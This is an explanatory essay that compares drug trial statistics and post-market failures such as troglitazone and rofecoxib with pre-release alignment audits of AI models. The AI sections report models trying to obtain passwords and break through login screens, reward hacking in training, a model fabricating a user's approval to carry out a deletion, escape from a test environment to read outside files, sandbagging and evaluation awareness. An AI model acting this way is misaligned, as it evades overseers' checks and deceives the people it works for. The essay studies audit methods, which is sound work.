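# What drug safety testing and surveillance teach about judging AI models from pre-release audits

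## What do drug trials and AI audits test before release?

Before a company can sell a new drug, it must test the drug on people and persuade a regulator that the benefits outweigh the risks. AI developers also test new models before releasing them. In the last few years, the leading developers have begun to look not only for errors and misuse but also for signs that a model deceives people, pursues its own goals or otherwise acts against what its developer or users intend. This kind of examination before release is called an alignment audit.

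Drug trials and alignment audits each cover a limited number of people or situations for a limited time, and the product may then reach millions. Each can also end in a null result, meaning that a test looked for a harm and did not find it. Someone then has to decide how much that result should reassure them. AI developers came to this decision recently, but drug regulators have faced it for most of a century. Regulators have developed calculations to help make it, designed trials around particular suspected harms, and built systems for monitoring drugs after approval.

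### How a drug reaches the market

Developers first test a drug in the laboratory and in animals. In the United States, they then apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal drug regulator, for permission to test it in people. The application contains the animal results, manufacturing details and a plan for each study. According to the FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research, a review team has 30 days to respond and can block a trial that would expose volunteers to unreasonable risk. The team rarely blocks a trial and more often sends comments meant to improve the study.

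Trials in people then follow a sequence of phases. The guide gives these typical figures:

| Phase | People | Length | Main purpose | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 20 to 100 | Several months | Tolerable dose, immediate side effects | About 70% |
| II | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | Early evidence of benefit, more on side effects | About 33% |
| III | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | Proof of benefit, most of the safety data | 25–30% |
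| IV | Several thousand | After approval | Safety in wider use | – |

Multiplying the rates in the last column suggests that only 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter phase I get through phase III. Many of the others fail because they do not work well enough or because the developer drops them for commercial reasons, so this figure does not measure how many dangerous drugs the trials catch. Phase III matters most for safety because it is the largest and longest stage. The FDA acknowledges that earlier phases may miss less common side effects. Even in phase III, some volunteers are usually in a control group and do not take the drug.

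Premarket trials are the studies done in people before a drug is approved. The developer submits the results to the agency, where physicians, statisticians and other specialists examine them. According to the guide, the developer should provide adequate data from two large controlled trials, although since 1997 US law has allowed the agency to accept one such trial with supporting evidence. Because hardly any drug is harmless, the reviewers judge whether its benefits justify its known risks for a particular group of patients, and they decide what the label must warn about. Study of the drug continues after approval through phase IV trials and reports from doctors and patients.

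Much of this system grew out of two disasters. In 1937 an American company sold sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, in a liquid form made with a poisonous solvent. No one had tested the mixture for toxicity, because no law required it, and more than 100 people died. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 then required manufacturers to give the FDA evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The second disaster was thalidomide, a sedative that a West German firm launched in 1957. It caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, most of them outside the United States. The FDA had not approved it because a reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking the applicant for better safety data until the news arrived from Europe, though some American patients received it as an experimental drug. Although the disaster concerned safety, the law Congress passed in response in 1962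 is best known for requiring manufacturers to show that a drug works as well as that it is safe. The law also required the FDA to approve each new drug explicitly. Before then, an application took effect by default if the agency didn't object in time.

### What an alignment audit consists of

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. When a developer releases one, it usually publishes a system card that reports its tests of the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, has more than 200 pages, nearly fifty of them on alignment. Anthropic has since released a successor, Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a section-by-section commentary by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), shows that the assessment of Mythos 5.2 has much the same parts.

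The simplest part of an AI audit is the scripted scenario. Testers repeatedly put the model in a fixed situation where misconduct is possible and count how often it misbehaves. Anthropic built one such test after noticing that some of its training tasks rewarded the model for guessing passwords. The model has to do a job on a computer but reaches a login screen and has no password. Every Claude model in the comparison tried to get credentials in every run, and Mythos 5.1 made more serious attempts to break through in about 20% of runs. OpenAI has a similar test, which gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%.

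A script can only cover what its writer thought of, so developers also use models to test other models. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic started from about 2,100 scenario descriptions, most of them handwritten, and ran about 4,100 sessions. In each session, an investigator model simulated the environment of the target model, the one being tested. The investigator could write the target's instructions, speak as a user, supply tools and make up their results, or rewind a conversation and try a different approach. In some sessions the target worked with real tools on an isolated computer. A separate judge model then scored the target's behaviour on several dozen dimensions, from cooperation with fraud to reckless use of tools. The investigators and the judge were all Anthropic's own models. The company regards the scores as useful mainly for comparing models, because the absolute numbers depend on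 which scenarios are in the set.

Auditors also review records of what the model has already done. Some come from training, where the model attempts many tasks and software rewards success. Anthropic ran classifiers on these episodes to find cheating, lying about completed work and misuse of credentials. In one large family of coding tasks, Mythos 5.1 cheated and earned a reward for it in about 0.06% of episodes, against 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models. Failed attempts to cheat were far more common. Other records come from Anthropic's staff, who use a model before its public release while software monitors the traffic. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, the software detected the model getting around restrictions to finish a task. Once, when a deletion required the user's explicit approval, the model made up a quotation from the user.

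Besides testing behaviour, researchers can examine the model's internals, the numerical activity that produces its answers, for signs of what the answers do not reveal. The forum writer cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, describes how this works for Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading internal activity goes through the transcripts of the automated probing, and a judge scores each one from 1 to 10 on whether a given internal state is present. A score of 6 or more means that the readings tie the state to a concrete choice the model made. In one such state, the model treats its situation as a test. The ability to tell that a test is under way is called test recognition, or evaluation awareness, and it has no obvious counterpart in a drug.

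Finally, developers let outsiders test their models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes alignment tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Outsiders can find what the developer's own tests miss. Among thousands of trials, one of Anthropic's partners found one in which Fable 5.1 had exploited a flaw in the test environment to read files outside it. The partner then searched its older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same. Anthropic rates the incident as minor but acknowledges that its internal evaluations missed it.

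These outside tests are short compared with drug trials. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers biological misuse rather than alignment, but it is one of the few reports that give dates for such work. SecureBio got access to the model on October 26 and delivered its final report on November 13, and OpenAI released the model on November 17. The release came 22 days after SecureBio first got access, whereas a phase III trial takes one to four years.

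Outsiders also work largely on the developer's terms. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, find that most third-party assessments rely on public information. When a developer grants deeper access, it does so by private contract and can influence the assessment's timing and scope and what the assessors publish. Brundage and colleagues would reserve "auditing" for rigorous verification by third parties with deep access to non-public information. Much of what developers now do before release would not qualify, and is closer to a drug company's own trials than to the regulator's review of them.

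The final decision also differs. The AI developer weighs the findings and decides whether to release the model, although some people have called for a body modelled on the FDA. Anthropic sets thresholds for some dangerous capabilities in advance, but Mowshowitz complains that judging whether a model has crossed one is still "a function of vibes", while granting that the decisions are usually good. Drug reviewers also use judgement, but they apply it to trials for which the company had to specify the main outcome and method of analysis beforehand.

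### Three claims in one null result

Trial reports often contain sentences like this invented one: "No serious liver injury occurred among the 3,000 patients who took the drug." An adverse event is any harmful event in a person taking a drug, whether or not the drug caused it. It is serious if it kills the person, threatens their life, disables them or puts them in hospital. A reader could interpret the sentence about liver injury in three ways.

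The sentence states only its weakest reading, "We saw no harm." This means that the investigators found no harm of the kinds they measured in those patients while the trial followed them. If nobody took blood samples, early liver damage could have gone undetected.

A claim that the rate of harm in future patients is below X also assumes that the investigators could recognise the injury and that the trial patients resemble those who will take the drug later. If both assumptions hold, we can use a simple rule to conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. This is only an upper limit, and the true rate could be zero or just under it. If it were just under the limit, nearly a thousand in every million users would suffer liver injury.

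No trial, however large, can show that a drug causes no harm, because a larger trial only lowers the upper limit on how often the harm could occur. Coming close to showing that there is no harm requires a different kind of evidence, such as knowledge of how the drug acts in the body that rules the injury out.

The same readings apply to a sentence in Anthropic's card. After listing the rare workarounds in its staff's use of Fable 5.1, the company writes that its monitoring "did not surface any instance of evaluation sandbagging, overtly malicious actions" or long-running strategic deception. (Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test.) Taken literally, this is the first claim, a narrow one about what the monitoring software flagged. To reach the second, a reader would need to know how many responses the software checked, how often it catches such conduct when it occurs, and whether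 Anthropic's employees use the model as the public will. The catch rate is the hardest of these to establish, because successful deception by definition goes unnoticed, whereas a patient with liver failure sooner or later turns up in a hospital.

People most want an audit to support the third claim, that the model has no such tendencies. Developers do not assert it outright. In a section heading of its *Risk Report* (2026), which covers slightly earlier models, Anthropic calls severe and pervasive misalignment that has escaped notice "unlikely given our alignment assessment". This version of the third claim is about how likely the model is to have a hidden trait at all, whereas the second claim puts a ceiling on how often an event could happen. A count of clean runs cannot by itself establish the probability of a hidden trait. Anthropic therefore also argues from other grounds, including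 its experience with earlier models and with the way it trained these ones, and combines the arguments into an overall verdict of "very unlikely".

Longer testing would narrow the gap between what a null result shows and what people want to know, but neither field can test forever, because sick people are waiting for the drug and AI developers are competing with one another. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) draw on medicine to argue that testing before release finds some risks early and cheaply, but that unexpected side effects, especially in groups that trials neglected, are nearly impossible to foresee, so monitoring has to continue afterwards. Medical researchers can check this argument against decades of records of what happened to patients once drugs with reassuring trials went on sale. AI developers have published alignment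 audits for only a few years. How much can they, and everyone who depends on their judgement, learn from the drug record about how far to trust a clean audit?

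## Why can a drug trial find no serious harm and still miss one?

The upper limit of 1 in 1,000 for a trial of 3,000 patients without a liver injury comes from a short calculation. Suppose a drug injures a proportion p of the people who take it, and that one patient's outcome has no bearing on another's. Each patient then escapes with probability 1 − p, and all n patients in the trial escape with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher the true rate, the less likely a clean trial becomes. Statisticians set the upper limit at the rate that would leave only a 5% chance of a clean trial:

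(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand brought it to doctors' attention in 1983, in a paper called *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* The approximation is close even for small samples. For 20 patients it gives 15%, and the exact answer is 14%.

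Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the same rule to surgery, using well-known published series of keyhole appendix and gallbladder operations. None of the series included a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb, but the upper limits on the rate of such injuries ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the number of patients in the series.

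The table applies the rule to drug trials of four sizes. The last column gives the chance that a trial of that size would include no cases of a harm that affects 1 user in 10,000.

| Patients taking the drug, none harmed | Upper limit on the rate | Cases per million users at that limit | Chance of missing a 1-in-10,000 harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% (1 in 33) | 30,000 | 99% |
| 1,500 | 0.2% (1 in 500) | 2,000 | 86% |
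| 3,000 | 0.1% (1 in 1,000) | 1,000 | 74% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 100 | 5% |

In the third row, a trial has 3,000 patients and the true rate of injury is 1 in 10,000. The chance of seeing no cases is 0.9999^3,000, or about 74%. If a million people then take the drug, about 100 of them will be injured. Most trials that do find a case will find exactly one, which the investigators may well attribute to something else. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, a company would need about 30,000 patients, ten times the upper end of the FDA's typical range for phase III.

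A rate of 1 in 10,000 is realistic for some of the worst drug harms. The FDA notes in its 2009 guidance to companies, *Drug-Induced Liver Injury*, that most drugs withdrawn because of liver damage had caused death or a transplant in at most about 1 user in 10,000. A typical development programme gives the drug to a few thousand people at most, so it will show no cases.

The rule of three gives an upper limit, which is easy to mistake for an estimate. Hanley and Lippman-Hand used the example of a contrast agent, which radiologists give patients to make organs show up on a scan. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and none of the first 167 patients given a new agent has had one. The rule of three puts the limit for the new agent at 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's rate, but that is no reason to think the new agent is twelve times as dangerous. *The Role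 of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) reworked the example with Bayesian statistics, which combine new data with prior beliefs. It started from the belief that the new agent was probably about as risky as the old one, with a 95% chance that its rate was less than five times as high. After 167 patients without a serious reaction, the best estimate of the new agent's rate was 0.022%, with a 95% chance that the true rate was below 0.11%.

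That answer is much more comforting, but mostly because of the starting belief. Winkler and colleagues show that several standard ways of expressing complete ignorance give very different upper limits for the same 167 patients, from almost zero to 1.8%. They conclude that analysts should state their prior beliefs openly rather than rely on a worst case. That seems right. Under the rule of three, the trial by itself can rule out only rates above roughly 3/n. Anyone who believes the rate is far lower is relying on other knowledge, such as experience with similar drugs, and should be able to say what it is.

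### Harms that also strike people who do not take the drug

So far the harm has been one that almost never happens without the drug. An example is aplastic anaemia, in which the bone marrow stops making enough blood cells. The condition is so rare that hardly any trial would include a case by chance. In *Premarketing Risk Assessment*, another guide for companies, the FDA treats a well-documented case of this kind as a reason for concern, whether or not the trial has a control group, provided there is no other likely cause. But some patients with heart disease will die suddenly whatever they take, so investigators can only detect the drug's contribution to these deaths by comparing rates.

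An event's background rate is how often it happens in similar people who do not take the drug. Suppose 1% of patients would have a heart attack during a trial without the drug, and the drug raises this to 2%. With 2,300 patients in each arm of the trial, we would expect 46 heart attacks in the drug arm and 23 in the control arm. Both counts vary by chance, and the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 8, so the expected gap of 23 is about 2.8 standard deviations.

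Those 2.8 standard deviations are what a conventional trial needs. By the usual two-sided 5% test, a difference counts as statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard deviations from zero. But the observed gap will fall short of the expected one about half the time, so the designers add a margin of 0.84 standard deviations, which makes 80% of such trials reach significance. This 80% is the trial's statistical power, the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. If p₁ is the background rate and p₂ the rate on the drug, the number of patients needed in each arm is roughly

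n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

This formula gives about 2,300 patients per arm for a rise from 1% to 2%, and about 7,700 for a rise from 1% to 1.5%. It divides by the square of the difference between the rates, so halving the difference more than triples the number of patients.

A harm is easier to detect when it has no background rate, because nobody has to separate the cases the drug caused from those that would have happened anyway. If a drug causes aplastic anaemia in 1 patient in 100, a trial with 300 people on the drug has a 95% chance of including at least one case, and one case is enough to start an investigation. If the drug instead raises the rate of heart attacks from 1 in 100 patients to 2 in 100, the company needs about 4,600 people across two arms to have even an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

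Harms that are hard to separate from ordinary illness can also affect more people. By the same formula, a trial with 1,500 patients per arm would detect a rise in heart attacks from 1% to 1.5% less than a quarter of the time. In a million users, that rise would mean 5,000 extra heart attacks, fifty times the number of cases of an injury that affects 1 in 10,000. The painkiller rofecoxib turned out to cause this kind of harm.

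The rarer an event normally is, the more patients a trial needs to detect an increase in it. Duijnhoven, Straus and colleagues (2013), in *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines*, calculated that detecting a doubling takes about 23,500 patients per arm if the event normally happens to 1 person in 1,000, and almost 118,000 if it happens to 1 in 5,000. They also considered the diabetes drug rosiglitazone. In 2007 a pooled analysis of many trials suggested that it raised the odds of a heart attack by 43%, from a background of about 36 per 10,000 patients. A single trial would have needed about 60,000 people to detect that increase. European regulators suspended the drug and the FDA restricted it, but the FDA lifted most of its restrictions in late 2013 after a re-examination of a large trial did not confirm the danger. With too few patients, regulators can miss a real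 harm or spend years unable to rule out a doubtful one.

Companies choose the size of most phase III trials to show that the drug works. The FDA acknowledges that these trials generally do not test stated hypotheses about safety or look for adverse events with a sensitivity fixed in advance. So if heart attacks "did not differ significantly" between the arms, a reader needs to know how large a difference the trial could have detected.

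### What regulators ask for

In 1994 regulators from the European Union, Japan and the United States agreed on how many people should take a drug before approval. Their guideline, E1, covers drugs that patients take for more than six months, continuously or intermittently, for conditions that are not life-threatening. They agreed on it through the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH), which aligns their technical rules, and the FDA published it as *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995).

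E1 calls for about 1,500 people to have taken the drug, including those who took it only briefly. Of these, 300 to 600 should have taken it for six months at the doses intended for patients, and 100 for a year. The six-month group is meant to be large enough to show delayed harms that affect between 0.5% and 5% of patients, and to show whether common side effects become more or less frequent over time.

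The regulators did not expect trials to characterise harms that affect fewer than 1 patient in 1,000. By the arithmetic above, a programme of 1,500 people would have about a 22% chance of including no case of a 1-in-1,000 harm. If none of the 100 patients treated for a year has a serious adverse event, the most we can conclude under E1 is that the one-year rate is probably no higher than 3%, by the rule of three. Among a million long-term users, a 3% rate would mean 30,000 serious events a year.

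The regulators accepted so loose a limit partly because the evidence they had suggested that most side effects first appear within a few months. They also listed circumstances in which a company should test more people, or test them for longer:

- Animal studies, related drugs or the way the drug behaves in the body suggest a harm that appears late or gets worse with time.
- The company needs to measure how often a particular rare harm occurs, for example because a similar drug causes it or because a worrying case turned up in an early trial.
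- The benefit is small, reaches only some of those treated (as when healthy people take a drug to prevent disease) or is uncertain because the trials measured a stand-in, such as a laboratory value.
- The drug may add to an already high background rate of illness or death. The trial then needs enough power to detect an increase of a size chosen beforehand.

Fewer patients may be enough if the drug is for a small group. The FDA later added that a larger programme may also be appropriate when a safe and effective alternative already exists. It also said that the 1,500 should include only people in studies that gave repeated doses, since some harms, including liver damage, tend not to appear after a single dose.

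Duijnhoven and colleagues object that E1 doesn't explain why it chose 300 and 100 patients. This is a little unfair, because the guideline does state what 100 patient-years without a serious adverse event can show, although it doesn't explain why a 3% limit is good enough. They would prefer 1,000 to 1,500 patients with long-term exposure, which would lower the limit to between 0.2% and 0.3%. They concede that requiring more patients could delay new drugs, which they think most patients and doctors would not accept, and that studies after approval may be a better way to look for long-term harm. The disagreement is mostly about when to collect the evidence and who bears the risk in the meantime.

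### How many people companies test in practice

When a disease is common, companies test a drug on about as many people as E1 recommends. *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval* (Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues, 2026) examined 498 medicines with new active substances that the European Union approved between 2011 and 2023. The median number of people who had taken the drug before approval was 1,787 for ordinary medicines and 333 for orphan medicines, which treat rare diseases. The right-hand column below applies the rule of three to the study's medians. The groups overlap because many cancer drugs are also orphan medicines.

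| Type of medicine | Median number of people tested | Upper limit if none had a given harm |
|---|---|---|
| Non-orphan | 1,787 | About 1 in 600 |
| Orphan | 333 | About 1 in 110 |
| Cancer | 588 | About 1 in 200 |
| Vaccine | 9,772 | About 1 in 3,300 |

Even these limits make the evidence look stronger than it is, because the counts include healthy volunteers and anyone who took even one dose. Far fewer people take the drug long enough in trials to reveal a harm that develops over months.

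The median for all medicines together fell from roughly 1,900 people in 2011 to generally below 900 from 2017 onwards. Bouwman and colleagues link the fall to faster routes to approval and the growing share of drugs for rare diseases and narrowly defined groups of patients. The change in the mix of drugs probably explains much of it. Duijnhoven and colleagues made the same count for 2000 to 2010 and found medians of 1,708 for ordinary medicines and 438 for orphan ones, not far from the later figures. But orphan medicines grew from about a fifth of approvals to more than a third. The median for ordinary medicines has changed little since the late 1980s, when it was 1,480 for successful British applications.

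One of the 2026 findings depends on how missing figures are counted. Bouwman and colleagues report that, among ordinary medicines for chronic use, the share falling short of the recommended exposure rose from 20% to 46%. The 46% includes as failures 57 of the 154 medicines whose public assessment reports gave no usable six-month figure. Duijnhoven and colleagues had assumed that medicines with missing figures complied. If we make the same assumption about the newer data, about 19% fall short, and the increase disappears. But for more than a third of these medicines, an outsider still cannot tell from the public record how many people took the drug for six months.

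Drugs that later left the market do not appear to have had smaller trials. The 42 withdrawn medicines in the 2026 study had a median of 1,710 trial participants before approval, against 947 for those still on sale, and the difference was not statistically significant. Duijnhoven and colleagues found the same pattern among six suspended or withdrawn medicines. This doesn't mean that trial size makes no difference to safety, because the 2026 study counted withdrawals for all reasons, and in 41 of the 42 cases the company's letter gave commercial ones. Drugs for common diseases also tend to have large trials and many competitors, which alone could produce this pattern.

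The one medicine withdrawn over safety was ingenol mebutate, a gel for actinic keratosis, a skin condition caused by sun damage. Europe approved it in 2012 after 1,165 people had used it, none of them for more than three days. It left the market in 2020 because it was associated with skin cancer. Trials with ten times as many people, treated and followed for equally short periods, would not have revealed a cancer that takes months or years to appear.

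### What more patients would not have fixed

The rule of three assumes that trial patients resemble future users, that the trial lasts long enough for the harm to appear, and that someone would notice it. Adding patients does not make these assumptions true.

Cerivastatin was a statin, the most widely used type of cholesterol-lowering drug. All statins occasionally cause rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle that can destroy the kidneys. By the time Bayer withdrew cerivastatin in August 2001, the FDA had received reports of 31 deaths from this condition among American users. Twelve of those patients had also been taking gemfibrozil, an older drug for blood fats, which slows the removal of cerivastatin from the body and raises its concentration in the blood severalfold. Doctors had a plausible reason to combine the two, since they act on different fats. But trials of a new statin usually keep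 patients off other cholesterol drugs to measure the statin's own effect, so even a trial ten times the size with the same entry rules would have had hardly anyone taking both drugs.

Randomly assigning patients to the drug or a control makes the two groups comparable with each other, but both may still differ from the public. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) points out that people who volunteer for studies may be unusually careful about their health, or unusually ill and out of other options. An average over all participants can also hide a high risk in a few of them. The FDA asks companies to exclude only patients who clearly should not take the drug, so that phase III includes very old people, people with several diseases and people on other medicines. It also recommends testing drug combinations that doctors are likely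 to prescribe, such as a new cholesterol drug with a statin.

None of the 2,510 people who took the diabetes pill troglitazone in the trials submitted for its approval had liver failure, and it went on sale in the United States in March 1997. The FDA later put the rate of severe liver injury at between 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 10,000. At those rates, a trial programme of that size would have a 43% to 78% chance of containing no case, so finding none was unsurprising. The injury could also take a long time to appear. Some patients who went on to liver failure fell ill within days of starting the drug, and others after more than two years. *Morlocks and Eloi* describes a woman taking troglitazone in a government diabetes prevention trial whose liver failed after seven months, even though doctors had been checking her liver enzymes regularly. She died after a transplant. *Lessons from the glitazones*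 (Gale, 2001) counts at least 90 cases of liver failure before the drug left the American market in March 2000, 70 of which ended in death or a transplant.

Although troglitazone's trials had no liver failures, they did show signs of liver damage. In 1.9% of those taking the drug, a liver enzyme in the blood rose to more than three times the upper limit of normal, a sign of damaged liver cells, compared with well under 1% of the placebo group. Two patients with extremely high readings also developed jaundice. The liver specialist Hyman Zimmerman had observed decades earlier that this combination is ominous. About one in ten patients who have it die or need a transplant. A healthy liver has a great deal of spare capacity for clearing bilirubin, the pigment that causes jaundice, so a damaged liver that can no longer keep up has lost much of its function.

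FDA reviewers call this Hy's law, and it lets them estimate the risk of a harm too rare to appear in the trial. If none of 3,000 patients has such a case, the rate of these cases is below about 1 in 1,000, and the rate of injury that is fatal or requires a transplant is probably below 1 in 10,000. Showing that by counting the severe injuries directly would have taken 30,000 patients. The inference depends on a known link between the milder injury and the severe one, and the FDA warns that the absence of such cases does not prove a drug safe, particularly if too few people took it for long enough.

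Bromfenac and ximelagatran show more clearly than troglitazone how the length of a trial matters apart from the number of patients. Bromfenac, a painkiller, showed little sign of liver damage in short trials. In longer arthritis trials, 2.8% of patients taking it had raised liver enzymes, compared with none on placebo. The FDA approved it in July 1997 for short-term use only, recommending a maximum of ten days, but doctors prescribed it to arthritis patients for longer. All the severe injuries occurred in people who had taken it for more than ten days, and the drug was off the market within a year. Ximelagatran, a blood thinner, did not make raised liver enzymes more common in short trials after joint surgery. In trials lasting more than 35 days, 7.6% of the nearly 7,000 patients taking it had raised liver enzymes, compared with 1.1% of those on the older drug warfarin.

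In the 1990s, American doctors prescribed the appetite suppressant fenfluramine to millions of people, often with phentermine in a combination called "fen-phen". In the summer of 1997, doctors reported 24 women on the combination whose heart valves had thickened and begun to leak. This harm was not especially rare or confined to unusual patients, but a mild leak causes no symptoms, and investigators in a weight-loss trial had no particular reason to examine the heart with ultrasound. When doctors did examine groups of users, they found abnormal valves in about 30% of them, most of whom felt well. The manufacturers withdrew fenfluramine and its close relative dexfenfluramine that September. The early surveys lacked proper control groups, but later controlled studies also found more abnormal valves among users, though the excess was smaller.

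The rule of three assumes that investigators notice every case. If they notice only a fraction s of cases, the upper limit rises from 3/n to 3/(s × n). When they notice one case in ten, a trial of 3,000 patients provides no more assurance than a trial of 300 with perfect detection. When they do not look for a harm and patients do not complain of it, s is close to zero, and the trial sets no useful limit however many people take part.

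A trial can also miss a harm that its investigators observed, because of how events are defined and classified. Investigators describe each event in their own words, and the company converts these descriptions into standard terms before counting the events. The FDA warns that a swollen face, which may indicate an allergic reaction, can end up under the general heading of swelling. Conversely, swelling of the feet, limbs and whole body can be counted under three separate headings, each with too few cases to attract attention. Hammad and colleagues add that studies tend to define harms less precisely than benefits. If doctors apply a vague definition of liver damage equally loosely in the treatment and control groups, the errors usually shrink the apparent difference between the groups, making the drug look safer than it is.

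Trials can miss some harms unless researchers look for them deliberately. The FDA gives the example of antidepressants. Many affect sexual function, but patients seldom mention this unless a doctor asks. The agency recommends targeted questionnaires because routine monitoring tends to underestimate or miss such effects. When it approved a low dose of fenfluramine in 2020 for a severe form of childhood epilepsy, it required heart ultrasounds before treatment and regularly during it.

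## What went wrong with rofecoxib?

Rofecoxib was an arthritis painkiller that the American company Merck sold as Vioxx. The FDA approved it in May 1999. Merck withdrew it in September 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. About 80 million people had taken it by then. Many people with arthritis have heart attacks anyway, so small trials could easily miss the increase. But by early 2000 a large trial had found a striking excess of heart attacks among patients taking rofecoxib, and the drug stayed on sale for another four and a half years.

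### A reason to worry before approval

Older painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen block two related enzymes. One, COX-2, helps produce pain and inflammation. The other, COX-1, helps protect the stomach lining, so people who take these drugs regularly can develop bleeding ulcers. Rofecoxib blocks only COX-2, so its developers hoped it would relieve pain without harming the stomach.

The two enzymes also affect blood clotting. COX-1 makes thromboxane in platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, and thromboxane makes platelets stick together. COX-2 appears to be the main source of prostacyclin, which keeps platelets apart and widens blood vessels. A drug that reduces prostacyclin but not thromboxane might make clots more likely, and a clot in a heart artery can cause a heart attack.

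Before rofecoxib was approved, Merck sponsored a study of healthy volunteers in 1996 and 1997, in which the drug roughly halved the breakdown products of prostacyclin in their urine. *What have we learnt from Vioxx?* (Krumholz, Ross and colleagues, 2007) reports that some Merck scientists were already worried about risks to the heart, and that the academics who wrote up the study softened their interpretation at Merck's request. Krumholz and colleagues disclosed that they had read Merck's internal documents while working for people who were suing the company.

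Ted Mayer, a lawyer for Merck, objected in a published reply to *What have we learnt from Vioxx?* (2007) that Merck had given the study to the FDA and discussed it with outside scientists, who also considered data suggesting that such drugs might protect the heart. On their advice, he wrote, the company set up independent panels to review suspected cardiovascular events in its later trials. David Egilman and Amos Presler, who co-wrote the article, replied that the FDA submission had left out the academics' conclusion about prostacyclin. Both sides therefore agree that Merck knew of the possible danger before approval, but they disagree about how openly it presented the evidence.

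According to Mayer, the application for approval included about 60 randomised trials with some 10,000 patients, which showed no statistically significant excess of clotting events. The programme was several times larger than regulators normally ask for. But Karha and Topol (2004) point out in *The sad story of Vioxx, and what we should learn from it* that approval rested on trials that lasted three to six months and enrolled people at low risk of heart disease. The main arthritis trials that Merck had submitted by then included only 12 heart attacks, according to a later pooled analysis.

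In the control groups of rofecoxib's arthritis trials, about 1.45 patients in 1,000 had a heart attack each year. Using the formula for trials with a background rate, a company would need about 16,000 patients per arm, followed for a year, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. The patients who later took rofecoxib were often much sicker. In Tennessee's Medicaid programme, which insures people on low incomes, more than 40% of rofecoxib users had a history of cardiovascular disease, and heart attacks were eight times as common among middle-aged and elderly people in the programme as in the trials. About 2,000 patients like these per arm would have been enough. The trials' power was therefore limited partly because of whom Merck enrolled and for how long.

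Even so, in a 1999 review quoted by Egilman and Presler, FDA reviewers noted that clotting events in six-week studies seemed more frequent on rofecoxib than on placebo, though they did not clearly increase with the dose. With so few events, the difference could have been due to chance. Together with the prostacyclin study, it was still a reason to run a trial designed to measure heart attacks.

### Five times as many heart attacks

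Merck instead ran a large trial, called VIGOR, to show that rofecoxib was easier on the stomach. Starting in January 1999, investigators in 22 countries randomly assigned 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis to rofecoxib or naproxen and followed them for a median of nine months (Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, 2000, *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen*). The rofecoxib group took 50 mg a day, twice the highest dose approved for long-term use. The investigators excluded anyone who needed aspirin or had had a heart attack in the previous year.

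| Patients who had the event | Rofecoxib (4,047 patients) | Naproxen (4,029 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Ulcer, bleeding or other confirmed upper-gut event | 56 | 121 |
| Severe upper-gut event | 16 | 37 |
| Heart attack, as counted for the published paper | 17 | 4 |
| Heart attack, including three the paper left out | 20 | 4 |

Rofecoxib more than halved the number of severe gut events, as Merck had hoped. The rofecoxib group had 21 fewer of these events than the comparison group, but 16 more heart attacks. The rate of death from cardiovascular causes was 0.2% in both groups.

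Naproxen users had heart attacks a fifth as often as rofecoxib users, and Bombardier and colleagues presented this as a benefit of naproxen. The explanation was biologically plausible because naproxen blocks COX-1 and so makes platelets less sticky, much as aspirin does, and doctors prescribe aspirin to prevent heart attacks. Bombardier and colleagues had anticipated such a difference. Independent committees reviewed cardiovascular events for a future pooled analysis, but the trial's plan did not include a separate analysis of them.

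VIGOR could not show which drug was responsible, because it had no placebo group. A fivefold difference would appear if rofecoxib multiplied heart attacks by five and naproxen had no effect, if rofecoxib had no effect and naproxen prevented 80% of heart attacks, or if rofecoxib doubled them and naproxen prevented 60%. Investigators could hardly have given people with painful rheumatoid arthritis a placebo for nine months, but they could have tested either drug against placebo in people with another condition.

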